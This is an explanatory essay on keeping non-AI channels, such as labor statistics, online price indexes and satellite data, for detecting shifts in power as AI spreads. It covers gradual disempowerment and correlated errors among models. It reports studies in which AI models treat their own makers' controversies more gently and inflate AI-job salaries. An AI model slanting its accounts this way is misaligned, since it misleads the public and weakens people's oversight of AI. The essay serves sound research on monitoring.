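# Non-AI channels for observing shifts in societal power

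## The argument for watching power without AI

Non-AI channels are ways of observing a society without using AI tools to collect, process or interpret the facts. Labor statistics, opinion surveys, newspaper reporting, court records and ethnography (long fieldwork among the people under study) began as non-AI channels. Some now use AI at some stage, so the label is a matter of degree. Interest in them as a safeguard comes from a worry in AI safety research that if AI changes who holds power, and people follow that change mainly through AI tools, a fault in the tools could hide it. The proposed remedy is to keep more than one channel for the same fact, so that people can still learn it if one fails.

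### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. It notes that these systems serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people, which is easier to overlook. Firms need workers, whose wages then pay for most of what firms sell. Ideas have spread only through human minds. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and a population that mostly cooperates. In the United States, labor has received around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP.

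AI could remove institutions' need for people. Firms that keep people in jobs a machine does more cheaply lose ground to firms that don't. A government that lives off taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens. Each step can be sensible for whoever takes it, and no AI system has to scheme. Kulveit and colleagues don't expect the economy, culture and the state to correct one another. A company that grows rich through AI can spend the money on lobbying and persuasion, and a state that steps in to redistribute income gains leverage over the people who now depend on it. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues class as an existential catastrophe. Their argument is based on incentives and describes a possible future.

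The milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, is harder to observe. People keep their wealth, or even gain, while their share of influence shrinks. GDP would grow quickly, so someone watching the usual indicators might see nothing wrong.

### What to measure, and who measures it

Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose new indicators. For the economy, they suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and the amount of money AI systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they suggest the proportion of widely consumed content that people, rather than AI, primarily create, and the number and depth of relationships between people and AI. For politics, they suggest the complexity of legislation, as a rough stand-in for whether a human can still understand the law, and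 the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security services.

They concede that for many of these systems "we lack external reference points" for judging how well the systems serve people. They discuss what to count, but they don't name a statistical office, university or newsroom that should do the counting, or discuss whether the counting might itself rely on AI.

Measuring the human share of popular content requires telling human text from machine text. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of sixteen investigators and researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute. It describes three approaches: relying on human eyes and ears, running software such as machine-learning classifiers, and attaching marks of origin such as watermarks. Experts dispute the accuracy of current detectors, and people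 can fake or remove watermarks. Classifiers are the practical choice for millions of articles, but using them makes the estimate of AI's influence over culture depend on an AI system's judgment.

Lai and colleagues also stress the need for a baseline, a record of how things stood before. Without one, nobody can show that anything changed. Nobody kept a systematic record of many of the things that people fear AI will damage. Of the 86 articles and reports on the harms of generative AI that they reviewed, nine claimed to measure an impact, all through one-off surveys or lab experiments on narrow topics. This is a practical reason to keep old channels running now, because an agency can't go back and collect data for the years it missed.

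A more elaborate proposal concerns power itself. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a 2025 conference paper, begin from the political scientist Robert Dahl's idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. For every pair of actors they propose to record six things:

A → B: (bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A, cost to B)

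Bases are resources, such as data or money, and means are the ways of using them, such as passing a law. Scope is the set of B's actions that A can affect, and degree is how much A changes the probability of each. The actors fall into four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. In a first, informal reading of recent trends, Kim and colleagues see the technology sector gaining power relative to the other groups.

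The index has no data yet. To fill it in, Kim and colleagues recommend a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise until the answers settle. They leave the panel to decide, among other things, who should do the measuring, though they imagine a mixed group of experts working under an established body such as Stanford's AI Index. They admit that the indicators will be crude; a count of press releases, for instance, is weak evidence of who sets the agenda. A more important limit here is that all four groups consist of people, and Kim and colleagues deliberately leave out the power of the algorithms themselves. If authority passed to systems that nobody effectively directs, the index would probably record a gain for the technology sector.

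An objection in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, also applies to many of these measures. The post argues that adoption figures don't separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. Two software firms could both report that AI writes nearly all their code, even if engineers at one decide what to build, understand the result and reject what they dislike, while engineers at the other just click "approve." Kulveit and colleagues list the same distinction among their open research questions, so the objection extends their proposal more than it refutes it.

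The post proposes adding interviews and other social science studies of the people behind the number. It also suggests looking for signs that people can no longer predict what a system will do, feel disempowered, or rubber-stamp its decisions. An investigator can test for rubber-stamping by slipping in cases that the human overseer ought to reject and counting how many the overseer approves. A reply to the post points out that this misses institutional failures, such as an overseer who spots the problem but stays quiet for fear of liability. Interviews also miss any loss of influence that people haven't noticed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used conversation logs to study people's exchanges with the AI assistant Claude, but such logs cover individual users and don't show who runs a ministry.

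### The circularity argument

If AI does the measuring, the case for outside channels can be set out in four steps.

1. AI changes the distribution of power in the economy, the state and the culture.
2. People perceive that change through AI-produced accounts, meaning descriptions of society in which an AI system did the classifying, summarizing or interpreting.
3. The errors or slant of those accounts may concern that very change.
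4. So AI alone cannot certify its own account of the change.

The conclusion is modest. A company that audits its own books may have perfectly honest books; outsiders just have no good way to know.

The claim that power is shifting is the easiest of these to grant, because the argument doesn't need the shift to be large. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls, full disempowerment may never happen, but the circularity argument would still apply to a partial shift. It would apply equally if power moved to the owners of AI companies rather than to AI systems.

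There is direct evidence that some AI models favor the companies that made them. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), a preregistered study, asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts, and scored how favorable each answer was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own makers' controversies more gently than other companies' (p < 10⁻⁵ after correction for multiple tests). xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean total favoritism toward the maker and total hostility toward everyone else. Finke and Casper found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google. They note that a person chatting with one of these models could not detect the effect, which shows up only in statistical tests over many answers.

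On one question in *Value Leakage* (2026), however, about whether language models will lead to artificial general intelligence, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave the same estimate whether or not the post they were shown carried OpenAI's name. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly lower probability when the post carried Google's name. This is only one question, and a question about a forecast differs from one about a scandal, but the results are a reason not to assume that a model always flatters its maker.

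AI can also help expose favoritism toward one's own maker, because rival companies' models don't share it. Finke and Casper found it largely by comparing models with one another, and they used Google's Gemini to screen the news stories. Human help still mattered, since 41 topics suggested by four experts on AI policy and journalism led to 17 stories that the automated search had not supplied. A slant that all the models share is harder to find this way. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to estimate salaries for 2,004 jobs in US government records, half of them AI jobs and half closely matched jobs outside AI. The models overestimated pay for the AI jobs by 11.0% on average and for the others by 3.5%. When the researchers changed only the job title, the AI title raised the estimate by about 10%, while the real difference between paired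 jobs was under 3%.

All 11 models leaned in the same direction. Polling more models would have made the wrong answer look better supported. This is correlated error, where sources are wrong about the same things at the same time. Comparison with the government's wage records revealed the error. The models had no access to search or any other tool in this experiment. A system that looked up the records might have done much better, but it would also have been relying on them.

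The weakest premise is that people perceive the change through AI. Finke and Casper cite estimates that about 9% of online news articles are at least partly AI-generated and that at least 30% of new web pages in Google's search results contain substantial AI text. These figures don't measure who decided that a story mattered or who checked it. A reporter who spends a month on an investigation and has a chatbot tidy one paragraph has still done the observing. By the same 9% estimate, the large majority of news articles contain no AI text. Kulveit and colleagues write only that people "might" come to rely on AI for news and analysis. Duvenaud, one of their co-authors, has gone further in a forum discussion. He expects that people will sometimes notice AI's biases but that AI will still be the most trustworthy source for almost everybody, much as Wikipedia is now. He may well be right, but this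 is a prediction.

The premise is false if people still count the jobs, interview the voters and sit in the courtrooms, and if enough readers go to those sources directly. Society then has a view of power that doesn't pass through AI, even if most of the public reads AI summaries of it. The proposal to keep non-AI channels is in effect a proposal to keep the premise false, so the premise's weakness today is no objection to the proposal. That weakness does count against claims that AI is already hiding a shift in power.

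### Where AI enters a channel

A channel is a route by which facts about society reach the public. It has four stages: collection, processing, interpretation and publication. AI can enter at any of them. *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* (Wihbey, 2024) describes an imagined case that covers all four. Entrepreneurs launch an AI news outlet in an American region that has lost its newspapers. An AI agent collects material by scraping the web for government meetings, police activity and weather, and by emailing residents for comment. It processes the material by sorting it and pulling out the unusual items, then interprets it by deciding what matters in the community and how to frame it. The agent writes and publishes the stories, while a tiny human staff checks perhaps only those about the governor or the mayor.

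Mistakes are easier to repair at some stages than at others. If the raw notes survive, a person can sort them again or dispute the framing years later. But if nobody attended a council meeting and the agent missed it, nobody can go back to it. AI at the collection stage therefore seems the most serious for a historical record, though AI at the interpretation stage may do more to shape what readers think this week. "Non-AI" also describes a stage better than a whole channel, since a newspaper might send human reporters to every meeting and then let software choose the front page. If readers believe that an editor chose it, this is contamination, the entry of AI judgment or AI-generated material into a channel that people take to be human.

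Wihbey supposes that such an outlet would be fairly reliable, if a bit dull, and allows that it may be better than no news at all. He objects that AI models learn from the past, while democratic life keeps producing things that no past record contains. People know more than they can put into words. They hide unpopular preferences until they see others voicing the same ones. Sometimes they find out what they think only by arguing about it. Wihbey calls the resulting mismatch "epistemic anachronism."

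His clearest example comes from polling. Researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5 to simulate American opinion, and it did fairly well on issues that its training data covered thoroughly. But on the war in Ukraine, which broke out in 2022, it underestimated public support for Ukraine and failed to anticipate that liberals would favor US involvement. Current systems can search the web, so this kind of failure should be easier to avoid. A narrower version of the argument still holds, because search finds only what somebody has already published, and learning about preferences that no one has voiced requires asking people.

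It is less obvious that a human must collect the new data. In Wihbey's own hypothetical example, an AI agent writes to residents and collects their answers, which are new data in exactly the sense he cares about. His argument is strong against AI that stands in for the people whose opinions it reports, but much weaker against AI that only asks the questions.

Wihbey's argument about the next step is harder to answer. Once the outlet is running, residents read it, adjust their views and then supply the opinions that it goes on to report. If AI has already shaped what people want, he argues, then the effort to align AI with human values amounts to "AI aligning with itself." Critics can reply that human journalists have always framed the news and moved opinion too. Wihbey treats that reply as largely beside the point, which seems too quick, since the case for human channels depends on their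 errors differing from AI's, not on their being unbiased. His worry applies to human channels as well. A door-to-door survey by human interviewers would record AI-shaped preferences quite accurately, but the answers wouldn't show where those preferences came from. To find that out, a researcher would need answers to the same questions from before the tools spread, the baseline that Lai and colleagues found missing in so many fields.

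## Independent errors and when a second source adds a check

The case for human channels depends on their errors differing from AI's. For example, keeping both a reporter and an AI tool helps only to the extent that they miss different things. Probability theory provides a way to calculate this benefit.

### When two sources miss the same change

Suppose that a change really happens, and that each of two sources has probability p of missing it. Let r be the correlation between their misses: 0 if a miss by one source makes a miss by the other no more likely, 1 if they always miss together. Then

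P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

If two sources each miss a shift with probability p and their errors are independent, both miss it with probability p². If their errors have correlation r, that probability changes by the covariance of their scores, where a miss scores 1 and a detection scores 0. Each score has variance p(1 − p), so the covariance is rp(1 − p).

If each source misses 10% of changes (p = 0.1) and their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), both miss the same change 1% of the time. With r = 0.6, both miss it 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4%, of the time. The second source therefore removes about a third of the first source's misses when r = 0.6, compared with nine tenths when the two are independent. Correlation raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the sources are more accurate. If each misses only 1% of changes, r = 0.6 makes a joint miss about sixty times as likely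 as it would be under independence.

A less accurate second source can therefore be the better check if its errors are independent of the first's. When errors are independent, two sources that miss a change with probabilities p₁ and p₂ both miss it with probability p₁p₂. An independent source that missed the change 64% of the time would protect as well as the second source in the example with r = 0.6, because 0.1 × 0.64 is also 0.064. This favors keeping a slow and patchy channel if its errors are independent. The formula ignores false alarms, though, so a source that reported a change every month would count as perfect. It also assumes that someone acts when only one source reports a change.

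Correlated errors are hard to notice because they make sources disagree less often. If each of two sources misses a change with probability p, and their misses have correlation r, then exactly one of them misses it with probability 2p(1 − p)(1 − r). With p = 0.1, that is 18% for independent sources and 7.2% for sources with r = 0.6. Anyone who judged these pairs by how rarely their sources contradict each other would pick the correlated pair, which is more likely to miss the change entirely.

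### Averaging many sources

Often the sources estimate a quantity, such as the share of national income that goes to workers, and the natural response is to average them. If each of k sources has errors with variance s², and every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is

s²(r + (1 − r)/k)

The variance of the average of k sources is the sum of k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of r·s², divided by k². As k grows, the contribution from the variances shrinks toward zero and the total approaches r·s². The table gives the variance of the average as a multiple of s².

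| Sources averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

If sources have correlation r, k of them are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones, and never more than 1/r. *Odds Law* (2026) points out in a theoretical treatment of committees that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand members are equivalent to about ten independent ones. For yes-or-no votes, the paper adds that a large enough committee still gets the answer right if the members' common influences only add noise and never push most of them into error. But adding members doesn't help in a situation that makes most of them wrong together.

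A shared bias is worse because averaging doesn't reduce it at all. If every source reports the truth plus the same error b, plus some error of its own, averaging reduces the individual errors but leaves b unchanged. A correlation coefficient won't reveal b, since it measures how errors vary around their own averages; two sources can have r = 0 and still share the bias b. The inflated AI salaries that Trabelsi and colleagues found are an example of a shared bias.

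A constant bias matters less when measuring change. If a tool always overstates wages by 5%, its figure for wage growth is still correct. That figure can become wrong if the bias changes, for instance because a company replaces the model or because the bias depends on the thing that is changing. If a model overstates pay for AI jobs more than for other jobs, its estimate of average pay will rise merely because AI jobs become more common.

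### What a disagreement shows

If two sources describe the same thing and contradict each other, at least one is wrong. The contradiction doesn't reveal which.

Engineers have built useful safety systems that only detect disagreement between two programs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), a paper on software reliability, describes the control system for the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. Two programs run on separate microprocessors, and if their outputs differ by more than a set threshold, the system disconnects after a short delay and backup procedures take over. Railway signals around Gothenburg used a similar check and turned red when two programs disagreed. Neither system had to identify which program had failed, because stopping was safe. Society has no equivalent of a red signal, so when two accounts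 of who holds power conflict, people can only investigate.

When two sources disagree, users sometimes already know which to prefer. For example, they use the later number when the US statistical office revises its payroll figures. Otherwise they need a third source or an outside fact to decide. A third source helps only if its errors are independent of the errors in the other two. If two AI summaries contradict one field report, a majority vote will favor the summaries even when both repeat the same mistake.

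A source that disagrees with all the others can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 exam questions that all 37 language models it tested had answered incorrectly. On one question every model chose the same "wrong" answer, and on six others 36 of the 37 did. In at least some of these cases the answer key was wrong. The models' agreement was a reason to check the questions, but a person still had to read them and work out the answers.

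### Programs written separately

Engineers once hoped that people working separately would make independent errors. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, they should very rarely fail together.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The instructors told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Every program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

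Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million cases, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 126 such cases, a figure that follows from the test statistic Knight and Leveson report. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities shared faults, and about half of all the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles always gives the same result as comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may simply be harder than others, so that people working alone make mistakes in the same places. They concluded that the method would be less reliable than the theory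 predicted, not that it was useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents that write software. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the same kind of entry test. If the programs had failed independently, 115 joint failures would have been expected in a million cases, but there were 429. Many programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points, when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. The agents' programs had 3.7 times as many joint failures as expected, compared with about ten times for the students' programs. But among the agents' programs in Pascal, the language the students used, the ratio was 155. Whether the students' or the agents' errors overlapped more therefore depends on which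 programs are compared, but neither group's errors were close to independent.

Voting still helped the AI-written programs. Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible trio, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of the gain came from outvoting a few bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 cases and the worst trio failed 419, which is also the number of joint failures within each language. Voting removed the individual mistakes but left the shared one, much as expected from the formula's floor.

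### How often language models make the same mistake

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used two public leaderboards, one with 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models answering 14,042. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. Random choice is a slightly unfair baseline, because exam writers include tempting wrong answers that people fall for too. The 60% figure therefore shows that models don't err at random, but not that they share errors more than people do.

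More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions on Colombian law correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not always select it because the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

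In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate, using 1,000 items each already labeled by 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By the formula above, which Kohli takes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of independent judges of the same quality.

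Kohli also reports an effective size for the human labelers, between 4.0 and 5.8 depending on the dataset. These figures overstate how independently people err, because Kohli counted the majority view of the 100 people as the correct answer. A mistake that most of them shared would have been scored as correct. The figures are therefore weak evidence that people err more independently than models do.

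Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested stronger models from three rival companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model correctly picked the better of two responses 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The joint-failure formula gives about 7.4 for a pair with an 8% error rate, close to the measured figure. Using models from different companies made little difference. The average error correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's own models.

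Hossain and colleagues did find that it helped to add small open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run), whose average correlation with the leading models was only 0.07. Adding five of them to six leading models raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83, although the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. But a simple majority vote of this mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of just the three rival models. A weak but different source is therefore more useful for flagging cases that deserve a second look than as an equal vote.

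Better models may not always fail more alike. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems, and the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The task and the measure differ from those of Kim, Garg and colleagues, and the models were mostly older or smaller than those Hossain and colleagues used. Majority voting still captured only 43–44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Letting models look things up may not make their errors independent either. In a test of clinical questions, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that three models gave the same wrong answer slightly more often with standard document retrieval than without it.

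All these experiments compare models mainly with one another, on questions that already have set answers. The argument for non-AI channels depends instead on the correlation between an AI tool's errors about power and those of, say, a statistical office. That correlation would be very hard to measure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify an assumption of independence when failures are extremely rare. A large shift of power might happen only once, so people would have to judge independence by tracing who collects each source's facts, who pays for the work, and which tools the sources share. The degree of independence can change without notice, since a survey firm that starts using the same AI model as everyone else raises r.

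### Two official figures checked from outside

This kind of tracing is easier when the suspected fault is political. According to the timeline in *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021), Argentina's government took control of the national statistics office in 2007, after trying to identify the retailers the office sampled. This is capture, meaning control of a channel by those whose power it is meant to observe. From 2007 to 2011, official inflation averaged 8.5% a year, while inflation in an index that Cavallo, an economist, built from prices on retailers' websites averaged 20.1%.

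The gap showed only that one of the two indexes was wrong. Cavallo (2013), *Online and official price indexes*, provided evidence about which one by collecting online prices from the largest supermarket in each of five countries. It found that the online index came close to the official one in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. If online prices were misleading in general, the two indexes should have differed in those countries too.

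The online index was independent of the official one in how prices were collected, which is where the official index had gone wrong. Supermarkets post prices to sell groceries, and the statistics office had no part in gathering them. In other respects the two indexes were deliberately alike. According to the project's website, Inflación Verdadera ("true inflation"), its early food indexes used the office's own methods from before the 2007 intervention. VoxEU's *Billion Prices Project*, a later account of the wider project, notes that the project mostly collected prices for goods in the official basket, for which spending weights already existed. A difference in method could therefore hardly explain the gap between the indexes. But if the official basket had been a poor picture of what people buy, both indexes would have had the same flaw. Supermarket prices also leave out rents and most services.

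The other case is *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022), which compares reported GDP with satellite records of night-time light across many countries. Light grows with economic activity, but a 1% rise in light went with a larger rise in reported GDP in authoritarian countries than elsewhere. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, which would turn true growth of 3% into a reported figure of about 4%.

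Autocracies might differ in ways that change how much light an economy gives off. But Martinez reports in a 2018 draft that economic structure, urbanization, electrification and statistical capacity don't explain the pattern. The gap also widens when a government has more reason to exaggerate, such as before elections or in years of low growth. This timing is the most persuasive evidence of exaggeration, because a difference in lighting wouldn't follow the political calendar.

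The satellites were independent because the government being measured doesn't operate them and can't easily fake the light they record. A summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute calls the lights "largely immune to manipulation." But researchers have to use official figures to estimate how light converts to GDP, so they need some countries' figures to be roughly accurate. In a working paper, Chan, of Queensland University of Technology, used the lights to look for exaggeration in democracies and found that overstated growth preceded gains in popular support there too, about half a percentage point of voting intention for each 1% of overstatement. If democracies exaggerate as well, the 35% may measure only how much more autocracies exaggerate than democracies do.

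Neither outside source relied on people going out to gather facts. One was a program that copied web pages and the other was a satellite, while the captured channel in Argentina was an ordinary statistics office staffed by people. The outside sources were useful checks because they were independent, and human labor would not have made them more so. A human channel also has to be independent to add a check, although some facts reach only people. Prices and lights could not have shown who gave the order to change a figure, whether the staff resisted, or who gains from growth. An economy that produced the same output while paying workers less and the owners of AI more could look much the same in satellite images.

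## Labor statistics

Labor statistics record who has work, what kind of work it is, and what it pays. In the United States they come mainly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), a federal agency that combines two surveys with a set of tax records. These three sources are collected in different ways, so comparing them can reveal some of the errors in each.

### How the United States counts work

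The household survey, officially the Current Population Survey, produces the unemployment rate. Census Bureau interviewers contact about 60,000 households a month, in person or by telephone. The households form a probability sample, meaning that every household has a known chance of selection. According to BLS's *CPS Response Rates*, the interviewers try to reach each household eight times over 16 months. They find out whether people have a job, are looking for one, or neither, and they record details such as age and occupation.

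The employer survey produces the monthly number of jobs gained or lost. Businesses report by telephone or online how many people were on their payroll in the pay period that included the 12th of the month, how many hours they worked, and what they were paid. The sample covers about 26% of US employment, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress.

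Nearly every employer has to file unemployment insurance tax records with a state agency each quarter, and these records cover about 97% of employment. They arrive too late for a monthly report, but they don't depend on a sample or on voluntary responses.

The two surveys can disagree without either being wrong. Someone with two jobs counts once in the household survey and twice in the employer survey, and a self-employed person appears only in the household survey.

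### How tax records correct the payroll survey

BLS revises each month's payroll figure twice as late replies come in. Then, every February, it makes a benchmark revision, which replaces the survey's estimate for the previous March with the count from the tax records and adjusts the months on either side. GAO traces the July 2023 figure through these revisions. BLS first reported that employers added 187,000 jobs that month. Late replies changed the number to 157,000 and then to 236,000, and two benchmark revisions changed it to 184,000 and finally 148,000.

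BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) lowered total payroll employment for March 2025 by 862,000 jobs, or 0.5%, before seasonal adjustment. The average benchmark revision over the previous ten years, up or down, was only 0.2%. A 0.5% error in the number of jobs is a large error in the number of *new* jobs. Reuters reported that the same release cut job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, or from about 49,000 a month to 15,000. Anyone using these data to detect a shift in power is looking for changes, so the larger error matters more to them.

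One source of such errors is the way BLS handles new and closing businesses. New firms take time to enter the sample, so BLS uses a model fitted to past data to estimate how many jobs are added by openings and lost to closures. GAO notes that this works well in stable times but can go wrong when the economy changes suddenly, as it did in the recession of 2007 to 2009. Rapid replacement of workers by AI might be another such change. Tax records would still reveal the error, but perhaps a year late. BLS adjusted the model in February 2026, and BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) puts the revision for March 2026 at only −79,000 jobs. That is encouraging, but one calm year is a weak test of how the model would perform during a sudden economic change.

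The benchmark is a good example of a second source whose errors are mostly independent of the first's, since an unlucky sample or missing replies don't affect tax filings. But the same employers supply both figures, so contractors and workers paid off the books are missing from both. If firms replaced employees with contractors, both sources would show jobs disappearing. Only the household survey might show that the people were still working, but people with a few hours of gig work don't always mention it to an interviewer. BLS also compiles both figures, so the benchmark guards against a bad sample better than against capture of the bureau, whose commissioner the president fired in 2025. But the states keep the original filings, which would make a large falsification hard to hide.

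### Households that don't answer

From 2015 to 2025, the response rate fell from 87% to 69% for the household survey and from 62% to 42% for the employer survey. Brookings reports a rate of 64% for the household survey in November 2025, the lowest in recent history.

Fewer answers make the estimates noisier. According to BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), each respondent now stands for about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago, and a net change of fewer than 50 answers can move the national unemployment rate by 0.1 points. In April 2025, BLS relaxed its standard from a sample large enough to distinguish a 0.2-point change in unemployment from chance to one large enough for a 0.3-point change.

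A larger sample would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't help if the people who refuse differ from the people who answer. The true average for the population is a mixture of the two groups, weighted by their sizes. Subtracting it from the respondents' average gives the bias:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean)

Suppose that 68% of people respond to a survey, and that unemployment is 4% among them and 5% among everyone else. The bias is 0.32 × (4 − 5) = −0.32 points, so the survey estimate is 4% when the true rate is 4.32%. With the same gap and a response rate of 87%, the understatement would be only 0.13 points. A fall in the response rate from 87% to 68% could therefore make unemployment seem to drop by about 0.2 points when nothing in the labor market had changed.

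These figures are for raw answers, before weighting. Statisticians give more weight to groups that respond less, which removes the bias if, say, young people are both harder to reach and more often unemployed. Weighting doesn't remove the bias if unemployed young people are harder to reach than employed ones, because the survey can't weight by employment status, which it is trying to measure.

The formula also shows why BLS warns that response rates are a poor guide to non-response bias. If respondents and non-respondents have the same unemployment rate, the bias is zero however few people answer. Studies by Census and BLS staff found that the collapse in response early in the pandemic barely affected the unemployment rate. But the studies that GAO reviewed don't cover the years after 2021, and BLS has not published its own assessments of non-response in the employer survey, partly because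 it had trouble matching survey answers to tax records. So there is no good evidence of a large bias in the unemployment rate, but there is little recent evidence to rule one out.

In October 2023, Britain's Office for National Statistics suspended the unemployment figures from its Labour Force Survey after the response rate fell below one in five. For some months it relied on tax and benefit records instead. British economists lost their main measure of unemployment while the central bank was using it to help set interest rates. Response rates in the United States are far higher.

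The U.S. government canceled the October 2025 household survey during the federal shutdown. Tax records can still show how many people held jobs that month, but not how many were looking for one. Miller and Pitts (2026), at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, found that households newly enrolled since the shutdown have responded at persistently lower rates than expected from earlier trends. A gap of a few weeks in collection may therefore have affected later months' data too.

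### Where software assigns the codes

Statisticians can count written survey answers only after someone converts them into standard codes. BLS does this for its annual survey of workplace injuries, in which employers describe each case in their own words, such as "strained back catching a patient." Each case needs codes for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event that caused it, and the object or substance involved.

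People assigned all of these codes until the survey for 2014. BLS then trained a machine-learning model on many cases that people had already coded. The model proposes a code for each new case, and BLS accepts it if the model's confidence exceeds a set threshold. Staff code the rest. BLS replaced the original model, a simple statistical one, with neural networks in 2018 and then with a transformer, the design that also underlies chatbots, in 2021. The shares below come from BLS's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025).

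| Survey year | Occupation | Nature of injury | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 73% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 66% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 93% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 81% |

The share of codes assigned by the model dropped when new kinds of cases appeared or the categories changed, and BLS needed people again. In 2020 staff coded every case that mentioned Covid by hand, because the model had never seen one. In 2023 BLS adopted a new classification of injuries and had to convert the training data to it. That probably explains why the model's share fell by 23 points for the nature of the injury but rose for occupation, which uses a different classification. An agency that had let go of its trained coders would have found it difficult to return to coding by hand.

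The software may well be better than people at the routine cases. In Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019), a BLS official said that even the early systems were more accurate than trained staff, and that the neural networks made significantly fewer errors than those systems. This is the agency's account of its own system, but BLS had a way to check, since BLS slides recommend holding back a sample of cases and continually reassessing the software on it. The employers' descriptions also survive, so people could code them again, which makes automation at this stage very easy to reverse.

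Not all statistical programs are as automated. When NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace safety research, sought an algorithm for its data on hospital-treated injuries, trained staff were still assigning every industry code by hand.

### What the figures can show about power

Labor's share of income is the standard economic statistic that comes closest to measuring workers' economic power. It is the pay of all workers divided by the country's total income. If income grows by 5% in a year and pay by 2%, a share of 60% falls to about 58.3%, even though workers are better off than before. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and wage growth alone doesn't show it. Most of the figure for pay comes from the payroll and tax data. The share doesn't show why it fell, since stronger monopolies or weaker unions could have the same effect as AI. Economists also have to decide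 how much of a self-employed person's income counts as pay.

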